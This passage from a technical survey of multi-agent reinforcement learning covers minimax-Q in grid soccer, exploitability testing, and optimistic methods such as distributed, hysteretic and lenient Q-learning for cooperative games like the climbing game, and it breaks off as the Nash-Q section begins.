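1. With probability 0.2 the agent takes a random action. Otherwise it draws one from $\pi(s)$.
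2. It observes its reward $r$, the opponent's action $o$ and the next state $s'$.
3. It moves $Q(s,a,o)$ toward the target $r + 0.9\,V(s')$.
4. It solves the linear program for state $s$, and stores the resulting probabilities as $\pi(s)$ and the guaranteed payoff as $V(s)$.
5. It multiplies $\alpha$ by 0.9999954, which brings it down to 0.01 after a million steps.

The agent solves the linear program for the state it has just left, because one of that state's Q-values has changed. For the next state, it looks up the stored value. In soccer, the program has six unknowns (five probabilities and the guaranteed payoff) and one constraint for each of the opponent's five actions.

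In the standoff, $V$ starts at 1. With a learning rate of 1, the Q-values for a correct guess first fall to 0.9, and the linear program returns a 50/50 policy with a value of 0.95. The value falls to about 0.93 in the next round and eventually settles at 0.91. If the agent could choose only deterministic actions, the value would fall to 0.9, then 0.81, and continue toward 0.

Littman suggested using approximate or iterative solutions to save time on the linear program, since the program for a given state changes only slightly between updates. Computers are now fast enough to make the linear program practical for small games. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*, Ding, Su and colleagues (2022) timed several solvers on random games with six actions per player. The one they chose took 0.0015 seconds per game on a laptop, or 25 minutes for a million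 updates. A solver that lists every equilibrium took 0.75 seconds per game, or nearly nine days for a million updates. Under a bound in Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026), *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, doubling the number of actions for both players multiplies the linear program's worst-case time by about 11.

Another way to save time is to need fewer updates. Diddigi, Kamanchi and Bhatnagar (2019), in *A Generalized Minimax Q-learning Algorithm for Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, replace the usual target with

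$$w\,\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big] + (1-w)\,V(s),$$

where $V$ is the maximin value under the current Q-table. A weight $w$ above 1 overshoots the ordinary target, and the error then shrinks by a factor of $1 - w + w\gamma$ per round instead of $\gamma$. The largest safe weight depends on how likely the game is to stay in the same state. If every joint action has at least an even chance of changing nothing, $w$ can be 1.82 at a discount of 0.9, and 23 rounds do the work of 44. But if even one joint action always changes the state, the safe maximum is 1 and the method offers no speed-up. In soccer, two players moving across open squares always change the state.

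### The tournament

Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning. MR is the minimax-Q policy trained against a player that chose its actions at random, and MM is the one trained against a separate minimax-Q learner. QR and QQ are the Q-learning policies trained against the random player and a separate Q-learner, respectively.

He then froze the policies and tested each one against three opponents: the random player, a hand-built player with simple deterministic rules for scoring and blocking, and a challenger trained with Q-learning to beat that policy. Q-learning suits this task because a frozen policy is stationary.

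Each match lasted 100,000 steps. To imitate discounting, every step had a one-in-ten chance of ending the game in a draw. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won, with the number of completed games in brackets.

| Opponent | MR | MM | QR | QQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 99.3 (6,500) | 99.3 (7,200) | 99.4 (11,300) | 99.5 (8,600) |
| Hand-built player | 48.1 (4,300) | 53.7 (5,300) | 26.1 (14,300) | 76.3 (3,300) |
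| Its own challenger | 35.0 (4,300) | 37.5 (4,400) | 0.0 (5,500) | 0.0 (1,200) |

All four policies beat the random player almost every time, but QR did so much faster. It completed a game about every 9 steps, whereas MR, which had trained against the same opponent, took about 15. QR had learned how to beat a player that never blocks on purpose, while MR still played for the worst case. As a result, QR finished about 11,200 goals ahead of the random player, and MR finished only about 6,400 ahead.

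Against the hand-built player, QR's speed hurt it. It scored about 3,700 goals, more than any of the other three policies, but conceded about 10,600. MR roughly broke even. QR's goal difference was therefore about 6,700 worse than MR's, though it had been about 4,800 better against the random player.

QQ, which was also trained without allowing for the worst case, did best against the hand-built player. After examining the two Q-learning policies, Littman concluded that QQ had by luck found a defence that worked well against this opponent, while QR had happened on a strategy that did not. He thought a slightly different opponent could have reversed the results. He still found QQ's success surprising, because two Q-learners that train together have no convergence guarantee and often get stuck early.

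Against the challengers, results no longer depended on luck. Neither Q-learning policy scored against its challenger, because both attacked deterministically. MR and MM also lost overall, but each won more than a third of its games.

The gap between QQ and the minimax policies was smaller in goals than in win percentages. QQ never scored, but it conceded only 1,200 goals in 100,000 steps. MM won about 1,650 games and lost 2,750, a deficit of 1,100, and MR's deficit was about 1,290. Since the agents were trained to maximise discounted goals, not the share of games won, QQ was about as exploitable as MM and MR on this test. QR was far worse, with a deficit of 5,500. Testing against a trained challenger gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better challenger might have beaten any of the four by more.

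### Why the minimax policies fell short

The game treats both players alike, so a true maximin policy should at least break even against any challenger. Littman blamed the shortfall on training that had not converged. His results support this explanation, because a converged minimax-Q policy should not depend on its training opponent, yet MM did better than MR against both the hand-built player and the challengers.

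A million steps spread over 19,000 Q-values averages only about 53 updates each, and the visits are far from even. A strong opponent brings the learner into the positions that matter, which a random one may seldom do, but it can also keep the learner away from parts of the game. Littman acknowledged in his later retrospective that an opponent in a zero-sum game has no reason to cooperate with the learner's exploration, and that a learner that has seen only a fraction of the states may play extremely badly once its policy is frozen.

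The learning rate may also be at fault. Littman had no convergence proof in 1994, but later produced one with Csaba Szepesvári. Convergence requires learning rates with an infinite sum. Littman's rate shrinks by a constant factor at every step, so its sum stays below about 220,000 however long training lasts. Training for longer on the same schedule would therefore not have guaranteed the right answer.

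Littman considers R-max, a later algorithm, a major improvement on this point. It builds a model of the game from experience and assumes that states it has not visited enough give the highest possible reward. R-max plays near-optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps, counted over the agent's whole life, with no separate test phase.

Some critics questioned the test phase. An agent that keeps learning can correct a habit once an opponent starts to exploit it, so it may not need a randomised policy. Littman raised this possibility in 1994 but answered that a devious opponent could lead such an agent to learn a poor policy and then exploit it. He still thinks it reasonable to ask a learning algorithm for a good finished policy, though he concedes that the sharp break between training and testing is awkward.

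### The 2003 rerun

Greenwald and Hall (2003), in *Correlated Q-Learning*, returned to soccer on a smaller field and tracked whether the Q-values converged. With ordinary Q-learning, the values kept swinging, and the swings shrank only because the learning rate did. Foe-Q (minimax-Q) converged. In a position where the defender blocks the way, it learned to choose randomly between standing still and moving south, much as Littman had described. Greenwald and Hall's correlated target, which lets a shared signal coordinate the agents' choices, gave the same values as Foe-Q in this zero-sum game.

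Friend-Q also converged, but to a deterministic policy that relied on the opponent helping the agent to score. The joint-max and maximin updates converge equally reliably because both are contractions, so convergence does not show that a policy is sound.

### Trained challengers in Atari games

For video games, the Nash-DQN algorithm of Ding and colleagues replaces the Q-table with a deep Q-network, as the pot-lifting study did. The network outputs a payoff table for the two players' actions in the current state. Its target uses the equilibrium value of the next stage game, which is also the maximin value because these games are zero-sum.

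Ding and colleagues tested it on five two-player Atari games and a volleyball game, cutting each game off after 300 steps. They trained every method for 50,000 episodes, froze the policies, and trained a new deep Q-network against each one for 10,000 episodes. The table shows the new network's best smoothed score, so a lower score is better for the frozen policy. The four earlier methods learn best responses to an opponent's current or past policies.

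| Game | Best of four earlier methods | Nash-DQN | Nash-DQN trained with an exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volleyball | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Boxing | 27.63 | −74.57 | 36.92 |
| Double Dunk | 2.61 | −0.25 | 1.76 |
| Pong | 3.59 | −1.72 | 0.43 |
| Tennis | 2.87 | −0.35 | 1.88 |
| Surround | 1.32 | 1.03 | 1.33 |

In four of the six games, the challenger did not score above zero against Nash-DQN. In volleyball its score was close to zero and varied widely between runs, and in Surround it beat every method. The last column shows results for a variant that trains the main agent against an opponent learning to exploit it. This was meant to improve exploration, but it made the agent easier to beat in every game except volleyball.

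Boxing is the clearest example of an exploitable policy. Plain self-play, in which each agent learns to beat the other's latest policy, sometimes produced a boxer that hid in a corner. Hiding works against opponents that never learn to look there, but once the challenger found the corner, it won by a wide margin. The Nash-DQN boxer instead approached its opponent and fought.

A negative score means the challenger was not a best response, because these games are symmetric and a perfect challenger could always get at least zero by playing an equilibrium strategy. A challenger that loses at boxing by 75 points is far from a best response, so we can learn little from its score about how a good one would do. Ding and colleagues tested their challengers on small random games with known solutions, where the challengers came close to the best possible score, but an Atari game is much harder to learn.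 The researchers also trained some challengers five times longer. Nash-DQN remained hard to exploit in most games, but in Double Dunk the extra training helped the challenger. The table shows only the best model from five training runs for each method, so a typical run would probably do worse.

### Guarantees when most states go unvisited

When players take turns, the learner needs no linear program. *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (Anderson, Darken and Hespanha, 2025) studies games in which only one player acts in each state. The target adds the best next Q-value to the reward if the same player moves again, and subtracts it from the reward if the turn passes to the opponent.

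Their main concern is the problem that may have hurt Littman's policies. In a large game, training has to stop long before the learner has seen every state. With a single agent this does limited damage, because the final Q-values can still predict correctly what the final policy will earn, even if a better policy exists. But an opponent can steer play into states that the learner never visited, where the Q-values are meaningless, and the learner may then earn much less than predicted.

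Anderson and colleagues propose training the learner in turn against itself and against each policy on a list of known opponents, stopping only when no new states appear and the Q-values no longer change. The learner's table then gives a true floor, the minimum it will earn against any policy on the list. They tried this on Atlatl, a war game on a hexagonal grid, in a scenario with about a billion states and 16 expert-written opponents. Without training against the list, the red side earned less than its Q-value against some of the 16, while the blue side happened to be safe, much as QQ had been against the hand-built player. With it, both sides earned at least their floors after about 500,000 training games, which took roughly 20 minutes on a laptop chip. The floors tended to be lower than the Q-values learned without the list, and they do not cover opponents outside it.

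If the rules and transition probabilities are known, the agent can avoid the sampling problem and compute the maximin policy directly. Shapley's procedure always converges to it, but slowly. A much faster method from 1969 solves the stage games, fixes both players' policies, and computes the exact value of that pair, but it can cycle forever. Badger and colleagues show that a well-known 1991 repair can also get stuck, using a game with three states. Their own method takes the fast step only when it reduces the error enough, and otherwise falls back on correction steps or an ordinary maximin update. On games with 200 to 1,000 states, its median time was 2.3 seconds, compared with 253 seconds for Shapley's procedure. The 1969 method also took 2.3 seconds, so guaranteeing convergence added almost no time.

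### Search with simultaneous moves

AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess, combines a learned value for each position with a search through possible continuations. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (Becker and Sunberg, 2025) adapts it to zero-sum games with simultaneous moves and deterministic transitions. Every position in the search tree becomes a stage game, and solving each one exactly would mean solving Littman's linear program thousands of times.

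They use regret matching instead. An action's regret is how much more it would have earned in total over the rounds so far, against the strategies the opponent actually used. In each round, the player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive regrets. If both players do this in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, with an error that shrinks slowly, like $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. In a game with three actions per player, the bound on average regret is still about a quarter of the payoff range after 50 rounds, and takes 30,000 rounds to reach a hundredth of that range.

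The guarantee also covers only the average strategy, and the current strategy may keep changing. *The Harder Path* (2026) describes a growing literature on last-iterate convergence, in which the players' current strategies approach equilibrium. Last-iterate convergence is well understood when players have complete and noiseless information about payoffs, but much less so when each player sees only the payoff of the action it took. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) studies this harder case in games with many states.

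Becker and Sunberg compensate for short searches by training a network to estimate the maximin value of the positions where the search stops. The search results then become the network's next training targets. If every position in the search is solved exactly, looking ahead $D$ turns multiplies the largest error in these estimates by at most $\gamma^D$, or about 0.59 for five turns at a discount of 0.9. The program can also start regret matching from learned regrets and strategies. In a small pursuit game, this cut the players' combined gain from deviating from 0.251 to 0.150 when the learned quantities were exact, but it made the result worse when their errors reached 0.2.

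With 50 passes through the tree per decision, the learned values made a large difference in a full pursuit game, where an attacker tries to reach a goal before a defender intercepts it. Averaged over both roles, search guided by these values beat unguided search by 0.60, and adding the learned regrets and strategies gained only about another 0.05 in direct play. Guided search also won in a second game, where one satellite tries to keep another in view while the other hides behind the Earth or in its shadow. These matches were between related programs, each from a single training run. Nobody tested the finished programs against a challenger trained to beat them, and Littman's Q-learners failed to score in that kind of test.

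## The climbing game: optimism among teammates

Expecting the worst worked well in grid soccer, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Teammates share all gains and losses, so an agent that expects help is assuming its partner will do what is best for both of them. But finding the best joint action while the partner is also learning is difficult, even in a game with only nine payoffs.

### Two tables from 1998

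Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced two games in which agents A and B each choose among three actions and receive the same payoff. They play the same game over and over. This is the climbing game:

| | B plays b0 | B plays b1 | B plays b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays a0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A plays a1** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
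| **A plays a2** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The penalty game has a number $k$, zero or negative, in two of its corners:

| | B plays b0 | B plays b1 | B plays b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays a0** | 10 | 0 | $k$ |
| **A plays a1** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A plays a2** | $k$ | 0 | 10 |

The penalty game has two equally good joint actions, and the agents are penalized if each plays its part in a different one. The climbing game has one best joint action, but an agent that plays its part in it risks a reward of −30.

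Neither game has a next state, so an agent's assumption about its partner only affects how it ranks its own actions. For the climbing game, the rankings follow from these figures:

| Action | Average over a random partner | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | −6.33 | −30 | 11 |
| a1 | −7.67 | −30 | 7 |
| a2 | 3.67 | 0 | 6 |
| b0 | −6.33 | −30 | 11 |
| b1 | −5.67 | −30 | 7 |
| b2 | 1.67 | 0 | 5 |

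Agents that average over a random partner choose a2 and b2 and get a payoff of 5. Agents that maximise their worst case make the same choices if they don't randomise. If they do, A can guarantee 1.40 on average by playing a0 with probability 6/47 and a2 otherwise, but B can't guarantee more than 0. Joint max leads the agents to a0 and b0, with a payoff of 11.

A Nash rule may select the outcome worth 11 or the one worth 7, because neither agent can gain from either by changing its action alone. The outcome worth 5 is not an equilibrium, since B could switch to b1 and raise the payoff to 6. In another equilibrium, each agent plays its first action with probability 5/16 and its third otherwise, for an average payoff of 3.44.

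If the climbing game were the next state in a longer task, joint max would pass back a value of 11 to both agents. Maximin would pass back 1.40 to A and 0 to B, even though the two agents always earn the same reward.

### Why learners drift to the safe action

Claus and Boutilier distinguished two kinds of learner. An independent learner keeps Q-values for its own actions only, as in ordinary Q-learning. A joint-action learner observes its partner's actions, keeps a Q-value for each joint action, and predicts the partner's next action from how often the partner has chosen each one.

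The extra information made surprisingly little difference. A joint-action learner can learn that the top-left cell gives a reward of 11, but it still weights that reward by how often B has played b0. Its value for a0 is therefore roughly the average that an independent learner would have stored.

In the climbing game, the agents typically started at a2 and b2, which gives a reward of 5. After enough exploration, B learned that b1 gives 6 against a2 and switched. A then learned that a1 gives 7 against b1 and switched too, and they stayed there. Each of these steps needs only one agent to change its action, but moving from 7 to 11 needs both to change at once, and if only one does, the reward drops by 37.

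Claus and Boutilier argued that both kinds of learner almost surely reach a deterministic equilibrium if they keep sampling every action while gradually reducing exploration. That equilibrium may not be the best one. Learning can also be slow, because exploration becomes rarer and a joint-action learner with long experience needs many contrary observations to change its forecast.

This pull toward actions that are safe with a poor partner is called relative overgeneralisation. The term comes from research on coevolutionary algorithms, which evolve a separate population of candidate actions for each agent. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) defines it as a preference for a worse equilibrium over the best one because each agent's action in the worse equilibrium does better against arbitrary partner actions. The climbing learners don't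 fit this definition neatly, because the action that first attracts them belongs to no deterministic equilibrium.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) analyzes a similar table with equilibria worth 10, 6 and 4. Against a random partner, the action needed for 10 averages −3.33, while the action needed for 4 averages 1.33. Payoffs for the first action span 30 points, compared with 4 for the second, so uncertainty about the partner hurts the first action far more.

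Reaching the payoff of 11 is harder than keeping it. If B plays b0 but chooses uniformly at random in a share $\varepsilon$ of rounds, a0 earns $11 - 17.33\varepsilon$ on average and a2 earns $3.67\varepsilon$, so A keeps playing a0 as long as $\varepsilon < 0.52$. If B instead favours b2, a0 earns less on average than a2 however often B explores at random.

In the penalty game, a0 averages $(10+k)/3$ against a random partner and a1 averages 0.67, so the safe action, a1, has the higher average when $k$ is below −8. Claus and Boutilier found that learners reached a payoff of 10 less often as the penalty grew.

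Claus and Boutilier also tried making joint-action learners optimistic when choosing what to explore. Ranking each action by its best possible payoff worked badly in the penalty game, because the agents had no way to agree on one of the two optima. When the learners also considered how likely the partner was to play the matching action, they reached an optimum every time. An equal mix of the best-case and expected payoffs also reached an optimum every time, and lost less reward during learning. Claus and Boutilier called these experiments preliminary.

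### Distributed Q-learning: estimates that only rise

An independent learner can't look up the best joint action, because it doesn't know what its partner did. Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, found a way around this. Each agent keeps a table over its own actions and changes an entry only if the new target is higher:

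$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \max\big\{\,Q_i(s,a_i),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'_i} Q_i(s',a'_i)\,\big\}.$$

The entries have to start low, since an entry that starts too high can never decrease. In the climbing game they can start at −30. The first time A plays a0 while B plays b0, both agents' entries for their first action rise to 11, and later rewards of −30 cannot lower them. A's other entries end at 7 and 6, and B's at 7 and 5, so both agents choose their first action.

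The same rule works over many states if nothing in the task is random. Suppose every entry starts at or below the value its action would have if the partners always gave the best reply. Each target adds a reward that some joint action really produces to an estimate that is not too high, so neither the targets nor the entries can exceed that value. Each time the partners happen to give the best reply, the update leaves the entry with an error of at most $\gamma$ times the error in the next state, so the errors shrink toward zero if the agents keep trying all joint actions.

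The finished table contains

$$Q_i(s,a_i) = \max_{a_{-i}} Q(s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

where $Q$ on the right is the joint-max table from the start of the report. An agent that sees only its own actions can thus compute the joint-max value without storing the whole table.

Agents with correct tables can still fail to coordinate. In the penalty game, both agents have entries of 10 for their first and third actions. If each breaks the tie at random, half of their attempts end in the penalty. (Friend-Q learners have the same trouble with ties.) Lauer and Riedmiller therefore added a rule that an agent keeps its current choice until another action has a strictly higher entry.

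This works because teammates receive the same rewards at the same time. When a0 and b0 first produce 10, both agents see a new highest entry and switch to it together. If a2 and b2 later produce 10 as well, that only ties the highest entry, so neither agent switches. An agent can't rely on this coordination if its partner follows a different rule.

Garrido-Merchán writes that calculations like the one above, rather than any convergence theorem, justify the optimistic methods. That is too strong for distributed Q-learning, which has a convergence proof for deterministic team games, but it applies to the later hysteretic and lenient methods.

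### Luck that looks like a good partner

In 2002, Kapetanakis and Kudenko proposed a small change to the climbing game. When the agents play a1 and b1, they receive 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of 7. The average is the same, so the best joint action is still the one worth 11.

A distributed Q-learner eventually receives a payoff of 14 for its second action. It keeps 14 as that action's value and ignores every later 0, as if a mistake by its partner had caused it. The agents settle on a1 and b1 and earn 7 on average instead of 11. More training makes this more likely, because each round is another chance for a lucky payoff. Random transitions cause the same error over several states, since the table keeps the value of the best next state the agent has reached by chance.

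Joint-max learning with a full joint-action table doesn't have this fault. Its entry for a1 and b1 averages the 14s and 0s to 7, and it takes the maximum only over the partner's possible choices. The independent optimist takes the maximum over both the partner's choices and chance, because it can't tell them apart. It therefore succeeds in deterministic games partly because any variation in the reward for an action there comes from the partner's choices.

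### Two learning rates

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat introduced in 2007, lets estimates fall, but slowly. Let $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'_i} Q_i(s',a'_i)$ be the ordinary target. The update is

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a_i) + \alpha y & \text{if } y \ge Q_i(s,a_i),\\ (1-\beta)\,Q_i(s,a_i) + \beta y & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $\beta$ smaller than $\alpha$. If the two rates are equal, this is ordinary Q-learning. If $\beta$ is 0, estimates never fall.

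Take $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, so that good news counts ten times as much as bad. In the climbing game with a random partner, A's estimate for a0 hovers around the point where expected rises and falls cancel:

$$0.1\,(11 - Q) = 0.01\,(Q + 30) + 0.01\,Q, \qquad Q \approx 6.67.$$

The same sum gives 3.33 for a1 and 5.42 for a2. B's figures are 6.67, 4.76 and 4.17. The trap is gone because both agents now prefer their first action even while the partner chooses at random.

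Luck is still a problem. If the agents settle on a1 and b1 in the game with the 14-or-0 payoff, the estimate hovers around $14\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is 12.7 with these rates and so higher than 11. The estimate falls below 11 only if $\beta$ is more than 3/11 of $\alpha$, but A prefers a0 to a2 against a random partner only if $\beta$ is less than 1/7 of $\alpha$. No fixed pair of rates meets both conditions, which is a good reason to change the degree of optimism during learning.

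### Forgiveness that fades

Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013) make the case for lenient learning in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, a revised version of a 2005 report. They argue that low rewards early in training are weak evidence about an action, because the partner is still choosing badly. The same low rewards become informative later, once the partner has mostly settled.

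A test of the idea used a coevolutionary algorithm on a payoff surface with a wide peak of height 950 and a narrow one of height 1,050. The algorithm scored each candidate action by its best result with one or more partners. With one partner throughout, 250 runs averaged 960, so most had evidently ended on the wide peak. Nine partners, the best fixed number, gave an average of 1,042. Runs that started with ten partners and soon dropped to two averaged 1,047 with the same number of evaluations.

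For Q-learning, Wei and Luke give each action in each state a temperature $T$, which starts at 50 and shrinks by 0.5% whenever the agent takes that action. The agent always accepts a target that is at least as high as its current estimate. It accepts a lower one only with probability

$$1 - e^{-1/(\theta T(s,a_i))},$$

and otherwise leaves the estimate alone. The constant $\theta$ sets how long forgiveness lasts. With $\theta = 1$, the agent accepts 2% of bad results at first, 9% after 300 visits to the action, 63% after 780 and 95% after 1,000. By then it is practically an ordinary Q-learner.

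Wei and Luke tuned $\theta$ to each game. For the original climbing game they used ten million, which puts the 63% point at about 4,000 visits. With the 14-or-0 payoff they used 1,000, which puts it at about 2,200, and in a version where every payoff is random they used 10, which puts it at about 1,200. These values make sense because the more random the rewards are, the sooner the agent has to stop attributing low rewards to its partner's actions.

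In games with several states, an agent usually visits the early states most often, so their temperatures would fall before good values from later states had reached them. To counter this, Wei and Luke mix a tenth of the next state's average temperature into the current state's temperature after each step. Temperature also controls exploration. The agent chooses more randomly while its actions have high temperatures, and stops exploring once their average temperature falls below 2.

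### The comparisons of 2012 and 2016

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, ran each method on the matrix games for 500 trials of 1,000 to 5,000 rounds and counted how often the agents' final choices formed the best joint action. Wei and Luke ran 10,000 trials of 15,000 rounds and tuned every method separately for each game. Matignon and colleagues used one setting per method for all these matrix games, except for ordinary Q-learning, which had separate settings for the climbing and penalty games.

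In the table, the first figure is the percentage of successful trials in 2012 and the second is the percentage in 2016. A dash means the study reported no result.

| Method | Climbing game | With the 14-or-0 payoff | All payoffs random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16 / 17 | – / 18 | – / 18 |
| Distributed | 100 / 100 | 7 / 28 | – / 39 |
| Hysteretic | 100 / 100 | 82 / 75 | 0 / 26 |
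| Lenient | – / 100 | – / 99 | – / 90 |
| Recursive FMQ | 100 / – | 100 / – | 58 / – |
| SOoN | – / 100 | – / 100 | – / 87 |

The last two methods, recursive FMQ and SOoN, also track how often an action yields its highest known payoff. Recursive FMQ gives an action a score between its average and its maximum payoff, and the score is closer to the maximum when that maximum appears more often. If the partner always plays b1 in the 14-or-0 game, a1 has an average of 7 and a maximum of 14 that appears half the time, so it scores 10.5. If the partner always plays b0, a0 scores 11. Recursive FMQ works only in games with one state, and SOoN extends the idea to games with several.

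Each team's own method did well. Matignon and colleagues designed both hysteretic learning and recursive FMQ, while Wei and Luke designed their version of lenient learning and six of their twelve test games. Still, the two studies' results agree closely wherever they overlap on the original climbing game, and distributed and hysteretic learning rank in the same order in both studies on the 14-or-0 game.

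Lenient learning was in the statistically best group for finding an optimal policy in eleven of the twelve games. One of Wei and Luke's own games has random transitions and a trap in the values passed back from later states. Lenient learning succeeded in 73% of runs of that game, and ordinary Q-learning, which has no optimism, succeeded in 53%. The two permanently optimistic methods did worse, with hysteretic learning at 27% and distributed Q-learning at 23%.

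Matignon and colleagues found a similar reversal in Boutilier's six-state game. One agent's first choice leads either to a safe payoff of 7 or to a state where the agents get the best outcome if their actions match and lose 100 if they don't. Distributed and hysteretic Q-learning found the best outcome in all 200 trials, and ordinary Q-learning found it in 6%. When the safe payoff was 14 or 0 instead of 7, distributed Q-learning never found the best outcome, hysteretic Q-learning found it in 39% of trials, and ordinary Q-learning in 12%.

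The harm from ignoring penalties is clearest in their pursuit task, where two predators had to catch a prey on a 10-by-10 grid. The reward for a capture was 10, and the penalty for a collision or an unsupported attack was 50. After 10,000 trials, the distributed learners made about 25 captures per 1,000 steps and the hysteretic learners about 40. The distributed learners also received the most penalties in the last thousand trials, 6,109 compared with 3,333 for the hysteretic learners. Ordinary Q-learners received only 2,325 but caught the least prey. These figures are averages of just five runs.

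Some apparent successes depended heavily on the exploration schedule. In the penalty game with $k = -100$, ordinary Q-learners found an optimum in 97% of trials when their exploration temperature fell by 0.3% per round, and in none when it fell by 10%. Tuning is harder in larger teams, because each added agent raises the chance that at least one is exploring. In a five-agent penalty game with random rewards, ordinary Q-learning succeeded in 10% of trials, hysteretic learning in 56% and recursive FMQ in 94%.

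None of these methods came with a proof for team games with random outcomes. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* describes its results as the first formal guarantees that independent learners reach the team optimum in such games. The guarantees apply when every agent observes the global state.

### Teammates with other habits

In all these experiments the partners learned by the same method. Common interests don't guarantee how a partner that learned elsewhere will play. If B has settled on b1, a distributed Q-learner that has once received 11 for a0 keeps playing a0, and both agents get −30 every round, although a1 would earn them 7. Its update rule discards the −30 rewards that would otherwise correct its estimate for a0. An ordinary Q-learner that kept exploring would learn that a1 earns 7.

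Suppose A meets a new partner each round and chooses between the optimistic a0 and the cautious a2. If every partner plays either b0 or b2, a0 earns more on average when more than five in sixteen play b0. If every partner plays either b0 or b1, that share must exceed 36 in 47, or about 77%, because a0 earns −30 against b1 while a2 earns 6.

Wei and Luke recount experiments from 2006 in which lenient and FMQ learners easily found the best equilibrium when paired with copies of themselves, but struggled when their partners used different algorithms. The pull toward safe actions is therefore not always a defect. Panait and colleagues note that it shifts a search from the best result toward robustness, which some problems require. A partner with its own interests may also have no reason to help reach the outcome that is best for the agent.

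### From tables to deep networks

Deep Q-networks learn from a store of past steps, and in a team those steps go out of date. A bad result from early training may have come from a partner that now behaves differently. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Tuyls and colleagues, 2017) stores a degree of leniency with each step, so the agent can still discount a poor outcome when it replays the step later. The states are images, and there are too many to give each its own temperature, so an additional network groups similar ones.

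In one task, agents have to carry an object together, sometimes through narrow passages. Deep hysteretic learners did well on it when rewards were fixed, but with random rewards, lenient learners were more likely to converge to the best policy. Making the hysteretic learners less optimistic about steps near the end of an episode helped them considerably, but they still fell short of the lenient ones. This ranking was the same as in the small tables.

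Another approach trains the team centrally and lets the agents act separately afterwards. VDN, a widely used example, represents the team's value as the sum of one number per agent. QMIX allows more general combinations, as long as raising one agent's number never lowers the team's value. Each agent can then choose the action with its own highest number without consulting the others.

This doesn't remove the trap. If all joint actions in the climbing game are equally common in the data, the sum that best fits the nine payoffs gives a0 and b0 an estimate of −9.2, although their true payoff is 11, and gives a2 and b2 an estimate of 8.8, although their true payoff is 5. The agents would therefore choose a2 and b2. Neither a sum nor QMIX can represent that a0 is excellent with b0 and terrible with b1.

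*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports this kind of failure on a version of the climbing game. Both methods misestimated the joint payoffs, and QMIX reached the best return only in outlier runs where its top-ranked action happened to be right. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that such methods can sometimes cope when part of an agent's ranking of its actions depends on its partner, but struggle when most of the ranking does.

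The data collected during exploration make this problem worse. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that while teammates explore, most of an action's recorded results come from uncoordinated rounds. Training then mostly fits those results, which lowers the action's estimate. The paper proposes keeping the value network and changing exploration by adding networks whose estimates don't fall. These direct the agents toward promising actions, so good joint actions appear more often in the data.

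Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, returned to fully independent learners. Each agent in their MaxMax Q-learning trains two networks to predict a range for the next state, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of each of its coordinates. The spread mostly reflects what the partner might do. The agent samples states from this range, adds the one that actually occurred, and uses the best of them in its target:

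$$\max_{\hat{s}'}\big[\,R(s,\hat{s}') + \gamma \max_{a'_i} Q_i(\hat{s}',a'_i)\,\big].$$

A distributed Q-learner can learn of a good outcome only when its partner happens to cooperate, while a MaxMax learner can also predict a good outcome that lies between ones it has seen.

In one test, two agents had to enter a target area together and lost points if only one went in. With a small penalty for going in alone, MaxMax learners averaged a return of −15.7 over eight runs, hysteretic learners −19.1 and ordinary independent learners −30.9. A penalty two and a half times as large hardly affected the MaxMax learners, which averaged −18.0, but the hysteretic ones fell to −50.1 and the ordinary ones to −60.3.

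The method's theory assumes deterministic transitions and samples the agents could actually reach. But a range predicted separately for each coordinate may include combinations that can't occur, and a lucky transition can still be mistaken for the result of a partner's helpful action. Cutting off the extreme 5% at each end limits the error from rare lucky outcomes, though not from a coin toss like the 14-or-0 payoff. Still, Zhu and colleagues found that the method kept its lead when they made transitions and rewards random in one of their games.

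Tests of cooperation can also be misleading because trained agents tend to take a non-cooperative option whenever one is available, an earlier finding that *Certifying cooperation* (2026) confirms. Many generated test environments include such an option because their makers check only that the team can finish the task, which a single agent might be able to do alone. The paper's generator instead uses a solver to establish how much cooperation each layout requires, so that agents can't score highly by avoiding dependence on each other.

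## Two grid worlds: learning an equilibrium with Nash-Q

In grid soccer one player's gain is the other's loss, and in the climbing game the agents always gain or lose together. Most Markov games lie between these extremes, and Junling Hu and Michael Wellman designed Nash-Q for them in 1998. They later corrected their convergence proof, and *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) tests the algorithm on two small grid games, one where every equilibrium is worth the same to both agents and one where an agent has to give way to the other.

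### The two games

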